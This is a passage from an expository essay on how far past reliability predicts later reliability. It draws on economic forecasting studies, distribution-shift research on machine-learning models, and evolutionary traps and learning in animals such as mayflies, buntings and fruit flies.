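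Such a scheme can be slow to adjust after a correlation breaks. In 1,000 days on the veranda, forecasting a storm whenever the barometer falls is right about 888 times, while always forecasting calm weather is right 780 times. In the cabin, the barometer is right on only 66% of days. But its total of correct forecasts stays ahead for about another 880 days, so the scheme gives it more weight than the constant forecast of calm during that time. A forecaster who knows about the pump would stop using the barometer on the first day in the cabin. Schurz's scheme could include that forecaster among its methods, but would give their advice more weight only as their forecasts proved better.

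## How well past performance has predicted later performance

Researchers can test how far to trust a good record by measuring how well many signals did in one period and how well the same signals did in a later one. Economists have done this with indicators of growth and inflation, and machine-learning researchers have done it with thousands of trained models.

### Economic indicators in two periods

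Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They had up to 43 variables for each country. Most were asset prices, defined broadly to include interest rates, share prices, exchange rates, house prices and the price of gold. Economists had good reason to expect asset prices to be useful signals, because investors set them with the future in mind.

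Every indicator had to compete with an autoregression, which forecasts a variable from its own past values alone. A simple one is

inflation next year = a + b × inflation this year,

where the forecaster estimates a and b from past data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, inflation of 4% this year gives a forecast of 3%. The competing forecast adds past values of one indicator to the equation. For each date, Stock and Watson estimated both equations using only earlier data, and then calculated

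relative error = average squared error with the indicator / average squared error of the autoregression.

A figure below 1 means that the indicator improved the forecast. The figure was calculated separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99. The table covers forecasts four quarters ahead for 211 combinations of asset price, country and outcome.

| | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the autoregression in 1971–84 | 25% | 31% |
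| Beat it in 1985–99 | 36% | 26% |
| Beat it in both periods | 6% | 10% |
| Expected in both if the periods were unrelated | 9% | 8% |

The last row is the product of the first two. About a quarter of the inflation forecasts that beat the autoregression in the first period beat it again in the second, compared with 39% of those that had failed in the first. A forecaster would therefore have done slightly better by choosing among the failures. For output, forecasts that had beaten the autoregression in the first period did a little better in the second than those that had failed (32% against 23%).

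The logarithms of the relative errors in the two periods had a correlation of −0.22 for inflation and −0.21 for output. Across all 1,080 available forecasts, including those from indicators such as unemployment and the money supply, the correlation was −0.08. Many of these forecasts share a country or an indicator and so are not independent, which makes the small negative correlations weak evidence that good forecasts tend to turn bad. They are much better evidence against a strong positive correlation.

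The most prominent failure was the term spread, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. In the late 1980s several economists showed that it had predicted American growth well. Its squared errors for the United States were 0.48 times those of the autoregression in the first period and 2.51 times in the second. Measures of current economic activity were steadier. For example, inflation forecasts for Canada, Germany and the United States that used the gap between unemployment and its trend were either better than the autoregression's or only a little worse in both periods.

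Indicators that passed a Granger causality test were no more likely than others to forecast well in both periods. Economists often use this test to check whether an indicator's past values improve the fit of an equation that already contains the outcome's own past. Over the whole sample, 40% of the relations with inflation and 44% of those with output passed. But only 9% of the inflation forecasts and 12% of the output forecasts for two quarters ahead beat the autoregression in both periods.

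Some of the reshuffling must be sampling noise, because each relative error comes from only about fifteen years of data. Stock and Watson measured how much noise to expect with a simulation:

1. For each of 788 combinations with complete data, they fitted a model in which the relation between indicator and outcome never changes.
2. They used these models to generate 5,000 artificial histories of the same length as the real one.
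3. In each artificial history, they calculated the relative error for both periods and the difference between them.

The middle half of these differences spanned 0.12 in the artificial histories and 0.34 in the real data. The middle 80% spanned 0.27 and 1.00, respectively. If the two distributions have roughly the same shape, sampling noise accounts for only about an eighth of the variance in the real data, since (0.12/0.34)² is about 0.12.

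The rest came from real changes, which the simulation doesn't identify. Its artificial economies have shocks of constant size, while real economies became calmer in the mid-1980s, which could also have changed the relative errors. A separate test for changes in the equations themselves rejected stability for 78% of the inflation equations with asset prices and 71% of the output equations.

Stock and Watson think this instability makes economic sense, because an indicator's usefulness can depend on which shocks hit the economy, how developed its financial institutions are and, as in the Lucas critique, how the central bank behaves. They add that understanding afterwards why a relationship broke down is very different from knowing beforehand that it will.

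### Why the best past performer disappoints

Choosing a signal because of its record exaggerates its merit even when the world stays the same. Among the 1,000 useless weather signals, for example, at least one would probably have a perfect ten-day record by chance. If the signals do differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than its record suggests. Let m be the average reliability of all the signals, τ the standard deviation of their true reliabilities, and s the sampling error of one record. If both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the reliability to expect from a signal with a given record is

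m + k × (record − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²).

For an average of 70% and a τ of 3 points, the winner among 50 signals looks like this:

| Cases per signal | k | Winner's record | Winner's expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 82% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 77% | 76% |

With the shorter record, the measured reliability of the top-scoring signal falls by about eight percentage points on fresh cases, even if the signal hasn't changed. Someone comparing the two figures might mistake this for drift. Longer records remove most of the exaggeration, but they don't protect against real change, which makes the drop larger. If the signals' present reliabilities have a correlation of only 0.5 with their past ones, and the same average and spread, the signal that scored highest on the shorter record has an expected reliability of about 72%.

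The factor k is also the expected correlation between two equally long records of the same signals if their reliability doesn't change. A correlation near zero could therefore mean the old records were almost entirely luck. Stock and Watson's simulation makes this unlikely for economic indicators, because luck alone would have produced much smaller changes than they found.

Luck is harder to rule out for predictors of share returns, because researchers usually hear of a predictor only after someone has picked it for its record. Rossi describes 2008 work by Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch on the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets. Most models that had predicted the premium well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did worse than forecasting the historical average.

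Different predictors worked at different times. The ratio of companies' book value to their market value tracked the fall in share prices in 1974 and did well through the 1980s, but missed the large falls of the early 2000s. The gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds tracked the fall of 2008 and the recovery, but had predicted poorly in the 1970s and 1980s.

Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov repeated the earlier study with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables that other researchers had since proposed. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a statistically significant relation to the equity premium, even though the samples included the original periods in which the variables had looked useful. Half of the rest forecast poorly when the forecasts used only earlier data, and a small number still performed reasonably well. Selection alone would produce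 some of this decline, and some may have come from investors acting on the published findings.

### Averages of unstable forecasts

Stock and Watson also found that averages of these unstable forecasts did well, which counts against reading their first result as showing that nothing in an economy predicts anything for long. They took all the forecasts for a given country, outcome and date, dropped the highest and the lowest, and averaged the rest. For consumer-price inflation, the average beat the autoregression in 41 of 42 combinations of country, period and forecast horizon, and tied with it in the other. For a second measure of inflation, it beat the autoregression in 35 of 39 combinations, and its squared error was never more than 4% larger.

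An average helps when its members fail separately. If one forecast out of ten goes wrong by five points and the others are right, their plain average is off by half a point, and dropping the extremes removes most of that. More generally, if m forecasts have errors with variance v and a correlation ρ between each pair, the error of their average has variance

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Averaging ten forecasts removes 72% of the error variance if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, but only 9% if ρ is 0.9. Stock and Watson infer that the breaks were mostly specific to each indicator, so their effects partly cancelled in the average. Stock and Watson found support for this when they added the same extra predictor to every equation. Whenever that predictor failed, all the forecasts got worse at once, and their average improved less on the autoregression.

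In theory, giving more weight to forecasts with better records should improve a combined forecast. Stock and Watson note that in practice, combinations with such "optimal" weights often do worse than simple averages. One plausible reason is that the weights depend on past records, which can reflect luck and outdated relationships.

Averaging didn't remove the instability in every case. For American GDP eight quarters ahead, the average of the forecasts from asset prices had a relative error of 0.63 in the first period and 1.00 in the second, so its advantage disappeared.

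### Performance can change without a break in the model

Short examples by Rossi show why a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse. Suppose the outcome is

y = βx + ε,

where x is a signal with an average of zero and ε is noise that nobody can predict. A forecaster who ignores x and always predicts the average has an expected squared error of

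β² × variance of x + variance of ε.

With β and both variances equal to 1, the error is 2. If the variance of x rises to 4, the error rises to 5 with β unchanged, so a break in β isn't necessary for the error to change. If instead β doubles while the variance of x falls to a quarter, the error is 4 × 0.25 + 1, which is still 2, so a break in β isn't sufficient either.

The same holds for a signal's advantage over a benchmark. A forecaster who knows β and uses x has an expected error of 1, half that of a forecaster who always predicts the average, so the relative error is 0.5. If the variance of x falls to 0.25, the relative error rises to 0.8. The signal's relationship to the outcome is unchanged, but there is less variation for it to explain. Calmer economies after the mid-1980s could have reduced the value of some indicators in this way, but they can't easily account for a relative error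 of 2.51, because in this example a lower variance of x brings the relative error closer to 1 and never above it.

Rossi concludes that anyone who cares about forecasts should track their performance over time rather than rely on a single average. Her example is the inflation forecasts of the US Federal Reserve and of a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for most of the two decades after 1980. A standard test of the whole period found no bias (p-values of 0.81 and 0.80) because the errors in the two directions cancelled. A test applied to one stretch of years at a time rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

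Forecasts of output growth from the same two sources were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007 but badly underestimated the recession of 2007–09. Other economists found that some indicators could have helped then, but these differed from the ones that are useful in normal years.

### Accuracy on the line

In machine learning, past performance has often been a much better guide, at least for comparing models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on new cases from its training distribution and from a shifted one. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts.

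The table gives R² for some of these lines. An R² of 1 means all the models lie exactly on the line, and an R² of 0 means the line explains none of the differences between them.

| Original data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet images | New images collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–13 | Satellite images from 2016–18, worst region | 0.984 |
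| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

The lines are straight on a probit scale, which stretches differences close to 0% and 100%. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original data) + b.

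In these experiments, the line generally wasn't the diagonal on which the two accuracies are equal. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, models with original accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% score 63%, 78% and 87% on the shifted data. Their order is the same, but a user who expected the second model to stay 90% accurate would find it only 78% accurate.

Past records can therefore predict very well which model is better, even when they predict its accuracy poorly. Rankings are enough for choosing a model, but certifying one requires knowing how accurate it is. To calculate a model's current accuracy from its past accuracy, the user needs a and b for the present shift, which normally means testing at least a few models on fresh outcomes.

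*Agreement-on-the-line* is an attempt to do without those outcomes. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), when accuracies lie on a line, so do the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer, and the two lines have the same slope and intercept. When accuracies don't lie on a line, agreement rates don't either. A user can count agreements with only new inputs, and so can check whether the line exists and estimate it. Like ATC, which uses confidence scores, the method relies on a regularity that some shifts must break.

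### Where the relation vanishes or reverses

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions from the start. The clearest involved Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test how well models detect breast cancer that has spread. The test images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on images from the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, but training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced it.

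Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relation can reverse, so that models with better records do worse after the shift. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the answer, and corrupted the training labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on the original distribution went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relation was positive without the corrupted labels, and positive but weaker when they stopped training before the models had memorised the errors.

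A model can memorise a wrong label only by using features that have nothing to do with the right answer. Each of these features may have little influence, but a shift in the data can move many of them in the same harmful direction. Suppose a model classifies a case correctly when the case's score is positive, and the score is 1 before the shift. The model gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 0.1, and the shift changes each feature independently, lowering it by 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The model then gets the case wrong about 1% of the time with 10 irrelevant features, 76% of the time with 50, and almost always with 200.

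More training data can make a model less accurate on shifted data. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger training set contains more errors, and the model uses more irrelevant features to memorise them. In a simulation with a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets always raised accuracy on the original distribution, but lowered it on the shifted data when some labels were wrong.

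These exceptions may look rare only because researchers seldom test for them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable correlations and accuracy on the line (the correlation across models between accuracy before and after a shift) disappears. They found that most leading benchmarks still show this correlation, which suggests that they don't contain that kind of shift. They recommend looking for such shifts in natural experiments like a pandemic.

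Averages over a whole test set can also hide a reversal within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones in four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. They then searched the new collection for the set of images with the lowest correlation, and found 55,000 images, about 77% of the collection, for which it was −0.60. Models that were more accurate overall were less accurate on patients with an enlarged area around the heart or with diseases of the membrane around the lungs.

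The subsets that reversed the positive correlation varied in size. In an online-comments dataset, half the comments could produce a clearly negative correlation, while in a collection of drawings only 6% of the images could. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation in every dataset. The images that most models got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficult cases alone don't explain the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues also checked the reversal with models they hadn't used to find the subsets.

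The researchers chose the images to produce a reversal, so 77% isn't the share of patients for whom models with better records generally do worse. The finding shows how much the ranking of models depends on the mix of cases. A hospital whose patients resembled the selected ones would do worse by choosing the model with the best record, even if that record included a test at another hospital.

### Accuracy over calendar time

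Most of these experiments compare places or collections, and only a few follow models over time. In one of those few, the satellite image experiment, rankings held across a gap of at least three years. Levels of performance have been less stable. *Wild-Time*, published by Huaxiu Yao, Caroline Choi and colleagues in 2022, trained models on data from earlier years and tested them on later years, using yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers. Performance was on average 20% lower on the later data than on new cases from the training years, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not solve the problem.

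Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, using loans issued before 2010, and tested it on the loans of each later year. Their data covered 1.35 million loans from June 2007 to December 2018. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

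| Treatment of the model, 2010–18 | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Probabilities recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrained every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Retrained once and recalibrated twice, when tests showed drift | 0.641 | 0.032 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of default and the observed frequency. Recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but couldn't improve the AUC, because it left the ranking of borrowers almost unchanged. The model that was never updated gradually became worse at ranking borrowers after 2012. Retraining once recovered about three-fifths of the difference between never updating and updating every year.

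That difference is an imperfect measure of ageing, because the retrained models may have learned from more loans as well as newer ones. The selection effect also applies to the last row. Rahman and Tabassum compared 23 distinct versions on the same nine years and chose the drift thresholds mainly for steadiness, so the steadiness they report is probably too favourable.

A model's performance can decline over time even if the model is not out of date. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and tested it on the rest, divided into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. Yet Ozechi's tests found no sign that transactions with the same features had become more or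 less likely to be fraudulent.

Detectors trained on the later windows showed the same decline, so the age of the training data can't be the main cause. The frequency of fraud also fell, from 4.32% to 3.75%, but if precision and sensitivity both started at 0.27, that fall would have lowered the F1 score only to about 0.26. Unless the tests missed a change, the remaining possibility is that the mix of transactions shifted towards frauds that are harder to distinguish. Performance fell without a detectable break in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which is Rossi's point in another field.

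The largest documented gap in this group between performance in development and in use is for a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of medical-records software, supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals and reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. In a test on 38,455 hospital stays, published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. The two assessments differed in their patients and in how they defined and timed sepsis, so the gap isn't due only to the passage of time. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have been misled about how well the model worked.

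### What differed between the domains

Rankings of image models mostly carried over, while rankings of economic indicators didn't. One difference is that harder images reduce the accuracy of nearly every model, so the better ones stay ahead. When an economy changes, one indicator fails while another starts to work, which upsets the rankings. This also explains why averaging helped economic forecasters so much, since the errors of indicators that fail separately partly cancel. Averaging helps less when all the candidates get worse together, because few of their errors cancel.

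Past performance also predicts later performance better when the candidates are further apart to begin with. Suppose models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a shift moves each model by a further 3 points, independently of the others. The correlation between old and new accuracy is then 0.96. Among a few leading models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same shift gives a correlation of only 0.32. Miller and colleagues included very weak models as well as strong ones, which tends to raise R², whereas most of the economic indicators were close together, changing the autoregression's error only modestly. A nearly perfect linear fit across a thousand models is therefore weak evidence about which of the best two will be better next year.

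A third difference is how stable the link between the signal and the outcome is. A photograph of a cat will still show a cat in ten years, so the right answer for a given image is nearly fixed. Whether a given term spread precedes growth depends on central banks and financial markets, and whether a borrower with a given income repays depends on the state of the economy. But a fixed answer doesn't guarantee that a signal stays reliable. In the case of the tumour images, the same tissue has the same diagnosis in every hospital, but some models had learned to rely on image features that differed in the new hospital.

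In all the machine-learning comparisons, models' rankings carried over more often than their levels of performance. The age of the record explained little about what carried over. Models ranked in the same order on satellite images taken years later, but not on tissue from another hospital.

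## Cues that animals inherited or learned

Some birds begin to breed when spring days reach a certain length. In the past, that length came a few weeks before food for their chicks was most plentiful. Birds that responded to other day lengths raised fewer chicks, so today's birds inherited this response rather than working it out themselves. Like an economist's trust in the term spread, the response is based on the signal's past reliability, but the bird can't inspect that record.

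### How selection builds up a record

Suppose that some animals in a population respond to a cue, the rest ignore it, and each young animal copies its parent. In generation t, a responder leaves Rₜ surviving offspring on average, and a non-responder leaves Nₜ. Each generation multiplies the ratio of responders to non-responders by Rₜ/Nₜ, so

ln(ratio now) = ln(ratio at the start) + Σ ln(Rₜ / Nₜ), summed over all past generations.

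An inherited response to a cue spreads if the cue tracks survival or reproduction closely enough to give responders an advantage. If that advantage is 2% in every generation, responders go from 1 in 1,000 animals to 999 in 1,000 in about 700 generations.

Natural selection in effect adds up how well an inherited cue worked in each past generation. Every generation counts equally in this sum, whereas windows and exponential discounting give recent cases more weight. A few bad years therefore hardly change a total built up over centuries. The sum also includes only generations that have already bred. Present conditions can affect it only through future births and deaths, so animals rely on the cue before anything tests whether it works now.

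Selection also acts on a response only under conditions that have occurred. Herring gulls prefer to care for larger eggs, and Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015) note in *Experimental Evolution and Economics* that this preference seems to serve them well in nature. But when experimenters add oversized dummy eggs, gulls may sit on those instead of their own. Gulls had never lost chicks by preferring giant eggs, so selection had not set an upper limit on the preference.

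### Ecological and evolutionary traps

Biologists call such failures traps. An evolutionary trap arises when a sudden change, usually caused by people, breaks the link between a cue and an outcome, and animals that still respond to the cue survive or reproduce less well. The idea of an ecological trap dates from 1972. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, treat it as an evolutionary trap in which the response is a choice of habitat.

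Animals can also make the reverse error and avoid something that would benefit them. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (Greggor et al., 2019) describes animals that stay away from high-quality restored habitat or refuse nutritious new foods. It also includes wasted responses to harmless things, such as fleeing from passing tourists.

Animals may live in poor habitat because stronger rivals forced them there, so their presence doesn't prove that the habitat is a trap. In 2006 the ecologists Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto proposed a stricter standard. Researchers should show that animals like the bad habitat at least as much as an available better one, and that those that choose it survive or reproduce less well. Robertson and Hutto found only a few well-documented cases, though others have followed.

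Mayflies spend most of their lives in water as larvae, and the adults must find water again to lay their eggs. Light reflected from a water surface is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal plane. Few other things in a natural landscape polarise light this way, and at least 300 species of aquatic insects, including mayflies, use this polarisation to find water.

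Asphalt, plastic sheeting, dark windows and polished gravestones also polarise light, often more strongly than water does. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies were swarming, mating and laying eggs on dry asphalt roads near streams. The darker and smoother the road, the more strongly it polarised light and the more mayflies it attracted. Eggs laid on a dry road die. Water still polarises light, so the cue's sensitivity is unchanged, but its specificity has fallen because many dry surfaces now produce the same cue.

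Indigo buntings, small North American songbirds, began to choose dangerous nest sites although the cue they follow and the places that produce it stayed much the same. They nest in shrubby vegetation between open land and forest. When people clear land, they create long, sharp forest edges that still attract buntings, but predators that eat eggs and chicks travel along these edges.

Aimee Weldon and Nick Haddad tested the effect in an experiment published in 2005. They compared cleared patches of equal area, some of which were shaped to have 50% more edge than the others. Buntings preferred the patches with more edge, but pairs there raised significantly fewer young. Because the patches had the same area, the amount of habitat can't explain the difference.

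A population can escape a trap by evolving, but it may die out first. Suppose that only ten animals in a population of 10,000 ignore a cue. After a sudden change, animals that follow the cue leave an average of 0.8 surviving offspring each, while those that ignore it leave exactly one each. After 31 generations, animals that ignore the cue make up half of the population, but only about 20 animals are left in total. Schlaepfer and colleagues make the general point that a trap can lead to extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it has adapted.

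### Why an old threshold becomes wrong

Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains how animals can make harmful choices by following a cue that is as informative as ever. This can happen when what the cue signals becomes more or less common, or when the consequences of a mistake change.

Suppose that a seabird picks floating items off the sea. In the past, the inedible ones were bits of wood and pumice, and now they are mostly plastic. Let x be how much an item looks like food, π the share of items that are food, B the benefit of eating food, and C the cost of eating something inedible. Leaving an item alone gains nothing. The bird should eat an item if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

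P(food | x) × B > P(inedible | x) × C.

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

p(x | food) / p(x | inedible) > [(1 − π) / π] × [C / B].

The left side depends only on how well appearance distinguishes the two kinds of item, while the right side contains the base rate and the costs. If x has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds, and an average of 0 for inedible items and d for food, the bird should eat everything with x above the threshold

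x* = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − π)C / (πB)].

With d = 2, B = C = 1 and food making up 90% of items, the best threshold is −0.10. A bird that follows this rule eats 98% of the food and 54% of the inedible items. Eating so many inedible items is reasonable because they are rare and do little harm.

Now suppose the share of food falls to 50% and the loss from an inedible item triples, while food and other items look as different as before. The table gives the average gain per item the bird meets.

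| Share that is food | Cost of an inedible item | Gain with the inherited threshold | Gain with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 3 | −0.32 | 0.25 |

The inherited rule still benefits the bird after either change alone. After both changes, the bird would do better to eat nothing than to follow the rule, although it could still gain from the same cue by using a threshold of 1.55.

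The same formula also gives the result of the reverse error. A bird whose ancestors evolved under the conditions in the last row, but which now lives under those in the first, eats only 67% of the food. It gains 0.60 per item instead of the 0.83 it could gain. Too much caution therefore reduces the bird's gain in this example, whereas too little turns a gain into a loss.

*Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) extends the analysis to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore something, and uses these three options to distinguish severe traps from moderate ones. For example, an animal that ignores a danger makes a smaller mistake than one that approaches it.

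### Which animals fall into traps

Biologists use this framework to predict which species will cope with a new situation. Prey should respond well to an unfamiliar predator if their past predators were dangerous and false alarms did little harm, because both conditions lower the threshold for fleeing. They should also do better if they evolved with many kinds of predator, or if the new predator resembles one of those they evolved with. Greggor and colleagues cite Australian bush rats, which respond more strongly to new predators that are closely related to familiar ones.

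Animals may also lack a response to a cue because responding didn't help their ancestors. On islands without predators, animals gained nothing by reacting to the smell of a fox, and island animals often ignore such cues. Where winter temperatures didn't predict spring conditions, birds came to rely on day length alone. If a mild winter now does mean an early spring, these birds don't use the information available to them.

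Cues that used to be more reliable should also make stronger traps, and there is a good argument for this when the link between cue and outcome breaks. Suppose that polarised light used to favour water by odds of 100 to 1, and that warm, dry air counts against water by 10 to 1. If the two cues are independent, a mayfly that combines them correctly by their past reliability will treat a hot road as water at odds of 10 to 1. If polarised light had favoured water by only 5 to 1, the air would have outweighed it and the mayfly would have stayed away.

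The prediction fails, however, when only the base rates and the consequences of errors change. In the seabird example, a more reliable cue has a larger d. With d = 4, a bird using the inherited threshold gains 0.39 per item under the new conditions, compared with a best possible 0.46. There is no trap, because a bird that can easily tell food from plastic doesn't need to know how much plastic there is. Whether a reliable cue is dangerous therefore depends on which part of the old joint distribution has changed.

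There is little direct evidence for the prediction. The closest example that Greggor and colleagues give is the salmon, which memorises the smell of its home stream when young and follows it back years later to breed. The smell has been such a good guide that salmon depend on it heavily, and they have little else to go on when chemical pollution interferes with it. Greggor and colleagues think salmon are unlikely to learn to use other cues, such as visual ones, because they would have to overcome a deeply ingrained preference. This fits the prediction, but a test would have to compare cues whose past reliability is known to differ and measure how badly animals do when each of them fails.

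### When learning beats inheritance

An animal that learns can replace its ancestors' experience of a cue with its own, which is shorter but more recent. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) note in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* that theorists have long regarded learning as an adaptation to environmental change. But change can also make learning useless, because what an animal learns may be out of date by the time it acts on it.

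*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) divides change into two quantities. The fixity of the best action, f, is how often the best action stays the same from one generation to the next. The reliability of experience, r, is how often an animal's own experience correctly indicates the best action.

A fruit fly may have to choose between two places to lay eggs. Site A is better in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least 50%, and site B is better in the rest. The probability of choosing correctly is f for a fly with an inherited preference for A and r for a fly that follows its own experience. Learning is therefore better if r > f.

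Combining the two kinds of information doesn't help in this simple case. When experience favours A, both rules choose A. When it favours B, the odds that B is better are (1 − f)r to f(1 − r), which favour B only if r > f. So a fly that knew f and r would either always follow its experience or always ignore it.

The next table shows why the amount of change isn't enough to answer the question. It assumes that a fly's experience is right 90% of the time if nothing changes before the fly lays its eggs.

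| When the better site changes | Fixity (f) | Reliability (r) | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 90% | Inherited preference |
| At random between generations | 50% | 90% | Learning |
| At random between generations, and again before egg-laying | 50% | 50% | Equal, so inherited preference if learning has a cost |

Change between generations makes learning worthwhile, but adding more change within a lifetime makes it worthless again. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, found that "change" has different meanings in different models, and recommended standard measures. Without them, two models can seem to give conflicting results about whether change favours learning when one varies f and the other varies r.

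Learning has drawbacks. Burnham and colleagues describe an experiment in which flies that had evolved to learn better competed less successfully against other flies. If choosing the right site brings a benefit b and the ability to learn has a drawback of size k, learning is beneficial overall only if (r − f) × b > k.

Learning also takes time. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals that used a small neural network to predict the quality of food from a cue. Each animal could spend part of its life learning, which left less time for feeding. The relation between cue and quality changed every 1, 10 or 100 generations. Learning was less likely to evolve when conditions were nearly constant or lives were short.

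Once learning evolved, the time animals spent on it and their success depended surprisingly little on how often or how much conditions changed. Lifespan mattered more. Short-lived animals learned from fewer experiences but adjusted more after each one. Conditions never changed within an animal's lifetime, so the simulation tests only the effect of change between generations. It can't show that very rapid change makes learning useless.

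### Evolving flies that learn

Dunlap and Stephens tested their model by letting fruit flies evolve in the laboratory. In such experiments, researchers decide which eggs will survive according to where the females laid them, not how well the females learn, and see what evolves. Burnham and colleagues explain one precaution with a hypothetical example in which eggs from one site should be twice as likely to survive as eggs from the other. If the researchers kept every egg from the better site and half of the rest, the experimental population would grow larger than the control population, and crowding affects flies. So they should start every generation with the same number of eggs, such as 50, and vary only the share from each site.

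The first experiment in Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), lasted 30 generations and varied both how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. Dunlap-Lehtilä reports that the combination of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as the model predicts. In some environments selection acted against learning, which is hard to explain if the ability to learn is always an advantage.

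The thesis also describes an experiment in which flies could learn to avoid quinine, which tastes bitter to them, from an odour or a colour that came with it. Populations differed in whether the odour, the colour, both or neither was a reliable guide. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable odours learned better about odours than about colours, and the opposite was true where colours had been reliable.

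Animals that learn can still depend on outdated information. The flies learned from their own experience, but how readily they learned about each cue depended on which cues had been reliable for their ancestors. If colours became the better guide, flies whose ancestors had relied on odours would be slow to learn to use colours.

### What a reliable cue did for seed beetles

In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* (2025), Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues studied how cues affect learning within a lifetime. Female seed beetles (*Callosobruchus maculatus*) lay their eggs on beans. They look for beans without eggs because larvae in the same bean compete with each other.

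The researchers put females in a dish where they had to pass about 35 beans carrying the eggs of a competing species to reach a patch of about 35 clean ones. Each female made five visits of ten minutes. About a minute before each visit, she received one of three treatments:

- Five clean beans, which correctly indicated that there were clean beans in the dish. This was the reliable cue.
- Five beans with more than ten eggs each, far worse than any bean in the dish. This was the unreliable cue.
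- No beans.

Females in all three groups got better at finding the clean patch, which shows that they learned. Those with the reliable cue found the patch faster, improved more from visit to visit and laid a larger share of their eggs on clean beans. The main analysis used 66,000 observations of 660 females, and a further trial with 270 females showed the same pattern.

It is less clear that reliability itself made the difference. The reliable cue was always clean beans, and the unreliable one was always heavily infested beans. Seeing a clean bean might make a female choosier whether or not it predicts anything. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to show clean beans to females on their way to a dish with no clean beans.

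Caddy and colleagues mainly studied a hidden drawback of good information. They compared inbred beetles, in which harmful gene variants have their full effect, with outbred beetles, in which healthy copies mask many of them. Inbreeding reduced expected fitness by 48% with the reliable cue, 60% with the unreliable cue and 64% with no cue. The difference between the reliable cue and no cue was clear, but the difference between the reliable and unreliable cues was not quite statistically significant.

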